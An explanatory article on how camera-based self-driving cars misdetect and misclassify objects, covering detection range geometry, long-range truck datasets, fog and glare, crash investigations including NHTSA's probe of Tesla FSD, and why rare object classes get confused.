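# Object recognition failures in camera-based self-driving cars, and testing beyond recorded drives

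## What a camera-based driving system does and how it can fail

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. The software has to keep track of where the lanes go, what else is on the road and how those things move. Engineers call the part that does this *perception*, and in a camera-based car it works mainly from ordinary video. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces the idea to the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, who put video cameras and a rudimentary driving system into two Mercedes sedans in 1994. The following year, his system did 95% of the driving on a 1,600-kilometre journey on open roads.

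Most later developers added two other sensors, lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing their reflections. Radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures how fast an object is approaching and works in fog, but its picture of the scene is coarse. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, uses lidar, radar and cameras on its robotaxis. Tesla's robotaxi design has eight cameras but no lidar or radar, which makes it a *vision-only system*. Engineers still disagree about whether cameras need a second type of sensor to check them.

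A camera measures only brightness and colour. The software has to infer from these that there is an object ahead, that it is a truck, and that it is standing still 80 metres away. So the software can misidentify an object even when the camera has recorded it clearly.

### From pixels to a path

A single camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about six million numbers, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. A neural network, which is a long chain of weighted sums, turns these numbers into a short list of objects. Engineers have adjusted the network's weights using many labelled examples. According to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), each entry in the list usually consists of a three-dimensional box (position, orientation, size), a class, and any other attributes the designers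 want, such as speed or the state of a turn signal. The classes may be as broad as "vehicle" and "pedestrian", or they may separate cars from bikes and trucks.

The network has both detected and classified objects here. *Detection* is reporting that an object is present and where it is, and *classification* is labeling what kind of object it is. Each entry usually also has a confidence score, and the software drops entries that score below a threshold. The threshold is a compromise because a low one lets through reports of things that are not there and a high one discards real objects.

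A single image shows little about motion, so a *tracker* matches the entries in successive lists to each other. Suppose the system processes ten images, or frames, per second, and a box labelled "pedestrian" shifts 14 centimetres to the left from each frame to the next. The tracker treats these boxes as one person and calculates a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. A prediction step then estimates that in three seconds the person will be 4.2 metres further left, which may be in front of the car. This step also uses the object's class, because software predicts different behaviour for a pedestrian, a cyclist and a parked van. Finally, the *planner* chooses the car's own path and speed, and in this case it should brake.

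Piazzoni and colleagues describe the object list as the true state of the world plus an error, and the car's response as the planner's output given that list. A collision can therefore come from a wrong list or from a bad decision based on a correct one, and it is easy to blame the wrong component. They ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, in a simulator, bypassed its perception and supplied the object list themselves. With a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, the car failed even when the list contained no error, so the fault was in the planner's decision and a better camera would not have helped.

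### When there is no list to check

That diagnosis depends on a list that somebody can read and replace. An *end-to-end* system turns images into a path using one network, or several that engineers train together to improve the final path. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design is attractive because separate modules pass on simplified summaries, which may leave out something the planner needs. It also points out that many end-to-end systems keep readable intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space, so a tester cannot tell from the label "end-to-end" alone how much of a system can be inspected.

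Some systems are trained without object labels. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that proposes several paths, projects a corridor around each one into the camera images, and scores the path on the image evidence inside its corridor. One version was trained with no perception labels. This training does not require the network to identify a truck as a truck. If the network mistakes a truck for something harmless, the mistake appears only as a poor path, which can also have other causes.

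Worse, tests on recorded driving may not expose the mistake at all. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving? (2023)* reports an experiment with VAD, an end-to-end planner that receives the car's own speed and motion along with the images. Replacing the images with blank ones broke perception completely but hardly worsened the planned paths, as scored on recorded driving. This is probably because drivers mostly keep doing what they were already doing, so the car's present motion is a good guide to its next few seconds. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners (2026)* concludes that a low error on recorded driving is weak evidence that a planner reasons over the scene.

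### Misses, false alarms and confusions

*Cameras or Lasers?*, an essay for general readers by self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton (announced in Templeton, 2013, and later revised), describes two kinds of perception error, "blindness" and "ghosts". The standard terms are false negative, or *miss*, and false positive, or *false alarm*. A miss is a real object that the system does not report. If the miss lasts, the car may drive into the object. A false alarm is a reported object that does not exist. It makes the car brake or swerve for nothing, which is usually only annoying but can get the car hit from behind.

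Templeton's next category is misclassification, here called *confusion*, in which the system detects an object but assigns it the wrong class. He considered this less serious because a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, though the system may wrongly predict where the obstacle will move. He also considered a detectable sensor failure easier to tolerate than blindness, because the system can disregard the faulty sensor and the car can pull over.

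A wrong prediction about movement contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had lidar and radar as well as cameras, and detection worked. The NTSB, the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away at the car's speed. It classed her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not class anything as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and while it classed her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed that she was travelling along the neighbouring lane.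 The agency's report, as Streetsblog (2019) quotes it, connects the failed prediction with the repeated changes of class. The system was also designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied instead on an operator, who was looking down.

The system can also classify an object correctly but get values such as its speed or position wrong. An incorrect speed leads to an incorrect safe distance. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach (2021)* notes that a large enough position error amounts to two errors, a miss where the object is and a false alarm where the system places it.

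Testers use a conventional threshold to decide whether a detection is accurate enough to count as correct. They divide the area (or volume) shared by the reported box and the true one by the total that the two cover together. Piazzoni and colleagues note that one widely used benchmark requires a ratio of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. A box with a ratio of 0.6 for a real car therefore counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although a planner could probably have used it.

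Most papers report a score calculated from these counts, called *average precision*. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. Suppose a set of images contains four cars and the detector makes five reports. Ordered from most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. For each car found, we calculate the share of reports up to that point that are right. This is 1.0 for the first car, 1.0 for the second and 0.75 for the third, because three of the first four reports are right. The detector never finds the fourth car, which counts as 0. The average over the four cars is 0.69. Benchmarks vary the details of the calculation. The mean of the average precision over all object classes is called *mAP*. Neither score reflects whether the missed car was 200 metres away in a side street or directly ahead,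 or how long the detector missed it.

### Why one bad frame is harmless and fifty are not

Detectors often miss objects. *Failing to Learn (2017)* describes networks that detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, even when almost nothing in the scene has moved. It also describes trackers that keep following the object through the missed frames. Templeton compares a single missed frame to a blink.

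Piazzoni and colleagues tested how far this tolerance goes. Their simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while they randomly deleted that vehicle from the object list, varying the number and length of the gaps. The collision rate fell as the vehicle was detected more of the time, up to about 75%, and then stayed flat. The length of the gaps mattered much more. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

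Short gaps can still be dangerous, though. In another run, the list contained a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker repeatedly failed to match her to earlier frames and treated her as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half per frame, the system could no longer estimate her speed, so it did not predict that she would cross its path and did not brake. The planner needs to know that a pedestrian approaching from the side is moving to recognize the danger, whereas a vehicle straight ahead is in the way whatever its speed.

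*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that missed detections cause a crash when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, processing ten frames per second. The detector used lidar, but the same calculation applies to cameras. The tracker drops an object after nine misses in a row, and the car stops braking. In the worst case, the car crashes if braking is interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, which brings the total to 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary, uncrowded test frames, which the paper raises to 6.7% to allow for the sample size. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000.

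The result depends entirely on that condition, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. If the detector misses an unusually shaped car in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because that frame shows the same car in the same light from about a metre nearer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) lists weather, illumination and location among the causes of perception errors, and these also change little in a tenth of a second.

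Suppose one stopped vehicle in a thousand is of a kind the detector never recognises. The miss rate per frame rises from 5.2% to 5.3%, which nobody would notice in a test report, but the chance of a dangerous run of misses rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Templeton wrote in his essay that cameras may work 99% of the time, but that reaching 99.9999% means making errors 10,000 times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a million. People in the field often repeat this calculation.

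He does not say what the percentages count. Obstacles are the most useful unit, and he used them himself in Robohub's *LIDAR (lasers) and cameras together* (2017), where he argued that one error in 10,000 is too many for a car that encounters thousands of obstacles every hour. With 2,000 an hour, as an example, the rates come out like this:

| Obstacles handled correctly | Errors | Frequency at 2,000 obstacles an hour |
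|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 20 an hour |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | one every 5 hours |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | one every 500 hours |

For comparison, Templeton estimated that human drivers go about 6,000 hours between minor accidents. The two figures measure different things, since most perception errors hurt nobody, but when a system makes an error every five hours, its safety depends heavily on luck.

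The same rate can be acceptable for another kind of error. Templeton estimated that if the system fails to recognise one bird in 10,000 and brakes for it, the passengers get a needless jolt once every year or two. His example assumes that a lidar has already detected the bird and the camera only has to identify it. In a vision-only car the cameras must do both, and the tolerable error rate for identifying birds can't be used to set the rate for detecting people.

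His opinion of computer vision is separate from his arithmetic, and it is now dated. In January 2015 he told a reader of his blog that cars could not drive faster than about 25 miles an hour without lidar, and that changing this would take breakthroughs. In June 2025 Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin with camera-based cars, though Miller notes that they had safety monitors on board.

### What a test has to establish

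Any such rate applies only to particular roads and conditions. A system's *operating domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which its makers intend it to drive. Uber's test cars, for instance, drove themselves only on routes the company had mapped beforehand, and the one in Tempe was on an 11.2-mile loop. A miss rate measured on sunny afternoons is not evidence about rain at night, so a system whose domain includes rain at night needs separate evidence for those conditions.

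Most test data comes from *recorded drives*, also called logs, which are stored sensor data from real trips. Testers can feed them to each new version of the software. Recordings are easy to reuse and show real streets, but Guan and colleagues describe each one as holding one human driver's behaviour under one history of interactions. The cameras went only where that driver took them and recorded only what was there that day.

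Anyone who tests a camera-based system, or judges someone else's test results, therefore needs to know whether the system detects and correctly identifies the things that matter, early and consistently enough for the planner to act. They also need to know whether the test results still hold outside the recordings, when the car chooses its own path and encounters things the recordings don't include.

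## Measuring how far away the cameras detect objects

A detection is early enough if the car can still stop before it reaches the object. Anyone who measures detection range therefore needs the stopping distance first:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

The first term is the distance the car covers before its brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while slowing down. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres. The reaction time must cover every delay between light reaching the camera and the brakes responding, including the frames a tracker needs to confirm a new object. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the total rises to 195 metres.

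Heavy trucks need far more distance to stop, because their brakes respond late and slow the vehicle less. With a delay of 2 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a truck at the same speed needs about 173 metres, or 285 if a wet road halves its braking. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping distance of 150 to 200 metres or more for a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h. Most public driving datasets come from cities and label objects only out to 70 to 100 metres, and a truck at 120 km/h covers 80 metres in 2.4 seconds.

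A truck also has to plan manoeuvres other than stopping, such as merging and changing lanes. Ghilotti and colleagues note that modern planners look 5 to 10 seconds ahead, which at 120 km/h means 167 to 333 metres, and they consider a range of 400 metres useful. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for more than 500 metres and justifies it by braking distance, although it gives the same 150 to 200 metres for a full stop. Merging and lane changes justify the extra range better than braking does.

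### How many pixels a distant object covers

The number of pixels an object covers in the image limits what any software can do with it:

pixels = focal length in pixels × object size / distance

The focal length, expressed in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. In an image 3,840 pixels wide, it is about 7,165 for a lens with a 30-degree field of view and about 1,109 for one with a 120-degree field of view, if we ignore the distortion of real wide-angle lenses. At 250 metres this gives:

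| Object | 30-degree lens | 120-degree lens |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 52 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide | 14 pixels | 2 pixels |

Two pixels are too few to identify a person. The 30-degree lens does much better, but at 10 metres it covers a strip only 5.4 metres wide, so it does not record a child on the pavement beside the car. Developers therefore fit several cameras with different lenses, and a detection range for the whole car is meaningful only if it specifies a direction.

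The camera's resolution can also be misleading, because the network often receives a smaller image than the camera records. Ghilotti and colleagues report that the camera-based methods they tested had to shrink 8-megapixel images by a factor of three because of computing limits. The car in the table would then cover 17 pixels instead of 52, and the pedestrian 5 instead of 14. A tester should ask for the size of the image that goes into the network.

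Classifying an object usually takes more pixels than detecting it, so as a car approaches an object, its system tends to detect the object before it can classify it correctly. Detection range and classification range therefore need separate measurements.

### Judging distance from a flat image

The planner also needs the object's distance, which a single image doesn't record. Software can infer it from the object's size, where it touches the ground, and motion. A neural network doesn't explicitly use the formulas below, but the same limits apply because it can only learn from information in the images.

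The software can rearrange the pixel formula to calculate an object's distance from its real height, but it has to assume that height from the object's class. Confusing one class with another can therefore also produce a wrong distance. For example, if the software mistakes a child 1.2 metres tall for an adult of 1.75 metres, it places the child at 58 metres when the true distance is 40.

Another method estimates distance from where an object touches the ground. On a flat road, the nearer an object is, the further below the horizon its base appears. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the base of an object appears 60 pixels below the horizon at 50 metres and 15 pixels below at 200 metres. A one-pixel error changes the estimate by less than a metre at 50 metres but by about 13 metres at 200. Hills also cause errors, as does braking, because it tips the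 camera forward.

This method also fails for anything that leaves the ground, as Volvo found in Australia in 2017. According to Gilboy (2017), in *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos*, the company's software estimated an animal's distance from where it appeared to be standing, so a hopping kangaroo seemed to rush away from the car and back again. With the camera height used above, a kangaroo 40 metres away whose feet are half a metre off the ground appears to be standing 60 metres away. When it lands a fraction of a second later, it appears at 40 metres again, and a tracker that uses those positions will calculate an absurd speed. Volvo had developed the software in Sweden using moose, which stay roughly level as they move, so more testing on moose would not have revealed the problem. Gilboy's account is a short news item without measurements and doesn't cover Volvo's current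 software, but the error follows from simple geometry.

Motion helps least in measuring the distance to objects straight ahead, where the car needs it most because those are the ones it could hit. As the car drives forward, objects to the side slide outwards across the image, and nearer ones slide faster. At 30 m/s, with the same focal length, a road sign 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side moves at 60 pixels per second. A stopped car straight ahead stays in place in the image and grows slowly. At 200 metres it is 18 pixels wide and, at ten frames per second, grows by about a quarter of a pixel per frame. Dividing its width by its rate of growth gives the time to collision, here 6.7 seconds, but at that distance a small error in the measured width is enough to hide the growth.

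A second camera adds a more direct measurement. Two cameras side by side record the same object at slightly different positions, and the shift between them equals the focal length times the distance between the cameras (the *baseline*), divided by the distance to the object. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres, the shift is 12 pixels at 50 metres and 3 pixels at 200. The distance error is approximately:

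distance error = distance² × pixel error / (focal length × baseline)

If the software's measurement of the shift is off by a quarter of a pixel, its distance estimate is wrong by about 1 metre at 50 metres and by about 17 metres at 200 metres. Quadrupling the distance makes the error sixteen times larger, because a quarter of a pixel is then a four times larger share of the shift, and that share applies to a distance four times as long.

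A wider baseline reduces the error in proportion. The truck used for TruckDrive carries stereo cameras about 1.57 metres apart, which would reduce the 17-metre error to about 3 metres. But the cameras have to stay aligned. Ghilotti and colleagues checked their sensors' alignment to within 0.015 degrees, and at a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a rotation of that size shifts the image by half a pixel.

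### What TruckDrive found at each distance

Ghilotti and colleagues at Princeton and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, built the TruckDrive dataset because existing datasets could not show how detectors behave at motorway distances. They drove a truck with 37 sensors, including 11 to 15 cameras, through eight US states over two years. The dataset holds 475,000 synchronised samples, of which people labelled 165,000. The labels include two-dimensional boxes in the images for objects up to 1,000 metres away and three-dimensional boxes for objects up to 400 metres away. About a tenth of the recordings were made in fog and another tenth in rain or snow, and a tenth were made at night.

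They then trained published methods on about 140,000 of the labelled samples and tested them on the other 25,000. The table gives the best camera result at each distance. The last two rows show the mean distance error of methods that estimate distance for the whole image.

| Task | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the image (mAP) | 0.639 | 0.546 | 0.432 | 0.153 |
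| Boxes in three dimensions (mAP) | 0.355 | 0.111 | 0.003 | – |
| Distance error, two cameras | 2.5 m | 8.3 m | 20.2 m | 40.9 m |
| Distance error, one camera | 2.7 m | 10.6 m | 27.5 m | 94.5 m |

Between 150 and 250 metres, the best detector still marks objects in the image fairly well, but the score for three-dimensional boxes is practically zero. The two scores come from different networks, so we should not subtract one from the other. The distance errors suggest why the three-dimensional score is so low. A three-dimensional box only counts as correct if it is at the right distance, and an error of 20 metres puts a car's box several car lengths away from the car, even if the direction is right.

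The stereo distance errors were also much larger than the geometry alone would cause. With the truck's baseline, a quarter-pixel error would put the distance off by about 3 metres at 200 metres, but the best method was off by about 20 metres. Ghilotti and colleagues point out that shrinking the images accounts for part of this. Better software could remove some of the rest. They tested only one camera-based method for three-dimensional boxes, so its result of 0.003 doesn't establish a limit for all cameras.

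### Telescope and the magnified middle of the image

Ewen and colleagues, from the same two institutions, designed a detector for distant objects. Most of an ordinary road image shows nearby things, while distant vehicles appear in a small region near the end of the road. Shrinking the whole image to a manageable size wastes most of the remaining pixels on objects that are already easy to detect.

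Telescope deals with this in two steps. A small copy of the image, 512 by 512 pixels, first goes through a network that estimates where the distant objects are, as a centre and a radius. The software then goes back to the full-resolution image, stretches the part around that centre, compresses the part further out, and only afterwards shrinks the result to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for detection. A point at a distance *r* from the centre moves to

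(1 − *w*) × *r* + *w* × tanh(2*r*), where *w* = (1 − *r*/*R*)²

inside the radius *R*, and stays where it is outside. Near the centre, *w* is close to 1 and tanh(2*r*) is close to 2*r*, so objects there become up to twice as wide and twice as tall. With the focal length of 3,304 pixels that Ewen and colleagues give for TruckDrive, a car 250 metres away is about 24 pixels wide in the original image. Squeezing the image to 1,024 pixels across reduces this to about 6, and the magnification can bring it back to about 12. Finally, the software converts the boxes it finds back to positions in the original image.

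On TruckDrive, Telescope scored 0.326 mAP beyond 250 metres, while the best of nine other detectors scored 0.185. Ewen and colleagues call this a 76% improvement. Most of the gain comes from a large pre-trained image network called SAM3 and a training method in which the detector learns to correct deliberately distorted boxes. When they tested the same network without magnification, it still scored 0.292. Magnifying the middle of the image raised the score by 0.034 beyond 250 metres but lowered it by 0.084 below 50 metres, where the compression shrinks objects. That may be a good trade-off for a truck on an empty motorway, but it would be a bad one in a town.

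The comparison depends heavily on the set-up. In the Telescope paper, DINO, one of the nine detectors, scored 0.189 between 150 and 250 metres, and Telescope scored 0.335. In the TruckDrive paper, DINO scored 0.432 in the same range. The two papers used different training and test conditions, so DINO's higher score doesn't show that it is better than Telescope, and scores from different papers can't be compared directly even when the dataset is the same.

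The distances are also estimates. Lidar does not reach most of the far objects, so Ewen and colleagues calculated each distance from the height of the labelled box and an average height for the class, as in the known-size method above. Their average for "person" is 0.70 metres, perhaps because many boxes contain only the visible part of a person. For a standing adult of 1.75 metres, the estimate is therefore 40% of the true distance. An adult 300 metres away is recorded as 120 metres away, and an adult has to be 625 metres away to enter the group beyond 250 metres. This makes the results by distance unreliable for people.

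On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, Telescope again beat the detectors it was compared with, but scored only 0.036 between 150 and 250 metres. The focal length in Argoverse 2 is 1,682 pixels, about half that in TruckDrive, so objects at the same distance cover about half as many pixels in each direction.

### What a score of 0.326 means for driving

The 32.6% is an average precision, which reflects false alarms as well as misses, so it is not the share of objects that the system finds. The version that both papers use also averages over ten thresholds for how well a box must fit, from an overlap ratio of 0.5 up to 0.95. This lowers the score for small objects, because the same error in pixels reduces their overlap ratio more. If the reported box for a car 52 pixels wide is 2 pixels too far to the left, the overlap ratio is 0.93. If the car is 8 pixels wide, the ratio is 0.6, and the detection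 counts as wrong at most of the thresholds. Telescope's score over all distances is 0.497 when averaged over the ten thresholds and 0.801 if a ratio of 0.5 is enough. The box does not have to be perfect if the planner only needs the information that a vehicle is standing in its lane.

The score also averages over classes, which hides differences that matter to a planner. Across all distances, Telescope scored 0.651 for cars but 0.454 for people and 0.397 for debris. The low debris score matters because lost cargo on a motorway is a good reason to want long-range detection.

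A more useful test measures the distance directly. Testers drive repeatedly towards a stopped car, a pedestrian dummy and a piece of debris, measuring the true distance independently. They record the distance from which the system reports each object continuously, ignoring gaps too short to make it lose track, and compare the results with the stopping distance. The average is the wrong figure for this comparison because it does not show how late the latest detections are. Suppose the average over 100 approaches is 210 metres, but in five of them the system reports the obstacle only at 90 metres. If the car needs 120 metres to stop, those five detections come 30 metres too late. After the reaction time, the car has 45 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at 19 m/s (68 km/h), which could kill someone.

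### Glare, fog and dust

These ranges assume a clear view. Fog scatters light out of the path between object and camera and scatters other light in, so the contrast between an object and its background shrinks by the same fraction for every metre of fog. If contrast halves every 10 metres, about 3% is left at 50 metres, and a detector that needs 10% reaches only 33 metres. By the stopping formula, a car with the original brakes and reaction time can stop within that range from up to 46 km/h. A longer lens hardly helps, because it spreads the same faint contrast over more pixels.

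Dust and smoke have much the same effect, but they can appear within seconds, for instance behind a lorry on a dry verge. In glare, light from a low sun scatters in the windscreen and lens and brightens the whole image. Pixels near the sun reach their maximum value and record nothing else, so glare can hide an object in one direction while the rest of the image looks normal.

Contrast can be too low even in clear air. In 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot, its earlier driver-assistance system, hit the side of a lorry trailer crossing the road. According to Teslarati, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a brightly lit sky. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, then asked Tesla how its system determines whether the camera input is "compromised or degraded".

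That question matters because an empty object list can mean either that the road is empty or that fog is hiding a stopped car. The system needs a separate check that estimates how far the cameras can currently detect things, and it has to act on the result by slowing down or warning a human driver in time. Templeton points out that a car can cope with a sensor failure it has detected, but that only helps if the car can reliably detect the failure.

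Such a check also makes errors. If it is too sensitive, the car brakes or sounds an alert on bright afternoons and drivers learn to ignore it, while a check that is not sensitive enough lets the car continue at full speed into fog. Tests need to count its misses and false alarms, as they do for the object detector, and measure the time between its warning and the moment the driver has to act.

### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

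NHTSA is now examining a check of this kind in investigation EA26002. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is software to recognise when the cameras' view has become poor.

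On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles.

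On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded this to an engineering analysis. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death. The agency is also analysing six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

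Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it would probably not have changed the other six. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also made a broader claim on an April 2025 earnings call, saying that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes, according to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation (2026). Better processing of the raw sensor readings could well recover detail that ordinary image conversion discards, but it can't recover anything from a pixel that has reached its maximum value, and it would not remove fog.

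The evidence shows that the check failed in particular cases, but nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many kilometres these cars drove with FSD in fog or glare, and supervising drivers presumably prevented some crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

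NHTSA has since asked Tesla for measurements that would help to settle this. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect an object and at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. Finally, it requests the number of correct and false results from the degradation check, and any loss in detection caused by efforts to reduce unnecessary braking.

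NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers. It requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. The letter does not disclose the document's contents, and the title alone does not show that radar would have helped in these crashes.

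Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". Tesla still had to provide the detection distances by 12 August. The public may never see those figures, since Tesla has asked the agency to keep earlier submissions confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

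NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to the Reuters report *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, published by KSL. The analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way.

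## Finding which objects the system confuses

A system can detect an object from farther away than it can classify it, and at the distances in between it may report the wrong class. This is often harmless because the planner treats the two classes much the same, as with a van and a car. It becomes dangerous when the planner treats the two classes differently, or when the software uses the class to estimate something else, such as distance. A tester needs to find out which classes the system confuses, at what distances and how often, and what the car does as a result.

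### Why a clear outline is not enough

A network can use the whole of an object to detect it. A school bus 100 metres ahead is a large yellow block, and almost any part of it is evidence of a vehicle. But American school buses also have a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. Drivers behind the bus have to wait while it is out. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the back of the bus covers about 2,900 pixels at that distance, and the sign covers about 70. If the software shrinks the image by a factor of three in each direction, the bus is still 16 pixels wide, but the sign is only 3. A police officer's raised hand is just as hard to make out, since at 50 metres it is about 4 pixels wide in the full-size image, on a figure 70 pixels tall.

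Most networks then reduce the image further by combining neighbouring pixels, step by step, into a coarser grid of cells. Each cell holds a set of numbers that describes its patch of the scene. Kyem, Asamoah and Aboah (2026) point out in *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* that this squeezes small objects into roughly a single cell. They work with lidar data, but camera networks coarsen their grids in the same way. A single cell can show that something upright is there but not where its hand is. Ghilotti and colleagues describe a similar loss in methods that convert sensor data into an overhead map. To cover long distances, these methods must use coarse cells, which erase small debris and lost cargo.

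### Near and small, or far and large

Darkness also hides a vehicle's outline. The image may show only two red lamps, and the software has to work out what they belong to. Suppose a motorcycle 60 metres ahead has two rear lamps 0.4 metres apart, and a car 210 metres ahead has lamps 1.4 metres apart. Dividing the spacing by the distance gives 0.0067 in both cases, so with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the lamps in each pair are about 13 pixels apart in the image.

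If the software mistakes the motorcycle for a car, it will probably also place it 150 metres too far away, because it will use a car's lamp spacing to estimate the distance. The lamps' height in the image could help correct this. Lamps 0.8 metres above the road, seen from a camera at 1.5 metres, appear 23 pixels below the horizon at 60 metres and 7 pixels below at 210. But if braking or a dip in the road tilts the camera by half a degree, the whole image shifts by 17 pixels, which is enough to cancel the difference. Brightness could also help, since a lamp looks about twelve times as bright at 60 metres as at 210. But lamps vary a lot in brightness, and a very bright one drives its pixels to their maximum value at either distance.

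The rate at which the lamps spread apart in the image does not distinguish the motorcycle from a more distant car either. If the test car closes on the motorcycle at 5 m/s, the spacing grows by a twelfth per second, exactly as it would if the test car were closing at 17.5 m/s on a car 210 metres away. The time to collision is 12 seconds in both cases, so a planner that relies on that figure can brake in time even with the wrong class. But the lamps are only 13 pixels apart in the image, so their spacing grows by only about one pixel per second, and the software has to assume a speed until it has measured that growth reliably. If it assumes that the supposed car is moving with the traffic, it has no reason to slow down for something 210 metres away.

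A higher closing speed makes the mistake easier to detect. If the test car travels at 30 m/s and closes on the motorcycle at 10 m/s, a car at 210 metres would have to be reversing along the motorway at 5 m/s to produce the same growth in the image. Software that checks whether the implied speed is plausible can reject that interpretation.

### Why rare objects get the common name

The software could leave such a pair of lamps undecided, but it will usually report a car because cars are so common. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 0.5% of the lamp pairs that look like this belong to motorcycles. Of 10,000 pairs, 50 then belong to motorcycles and 9,950 to cars. Suppose also that a glint above the lamps, which could come from a helmet, appears with 80% of the motorcycles and, because of chance reflections, with 4% of the cars. The glint is 20 times as likely to appear with a motorcycle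 as with a car, but it appears with 40 motorcycles and 398 cars, so a pair of lamps with the glint has only about a 9% probability of belonging to a motorcycle.

Software that always picks the more probable class will report a car here, so it will be right 91% of the time but wrong about every motorcycle. The odds would be even only if the clue were 199 times more likely with a motorcycle than with a car. A second clue as strong as the first would raise the probability of a motorcycle to 67%, but only if the two were independent. The next frame doesn't provide an independent clue, because it shows the same glint in the same light.

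The share of motorcycles also varies from road to road. In a lane where 5% of these lamp pairs belong to motorcycles, a pair with the same glint has a 51% probability of belonging to one. A network learns how common motorcycles are from its training data, which may not match the road the car is on.

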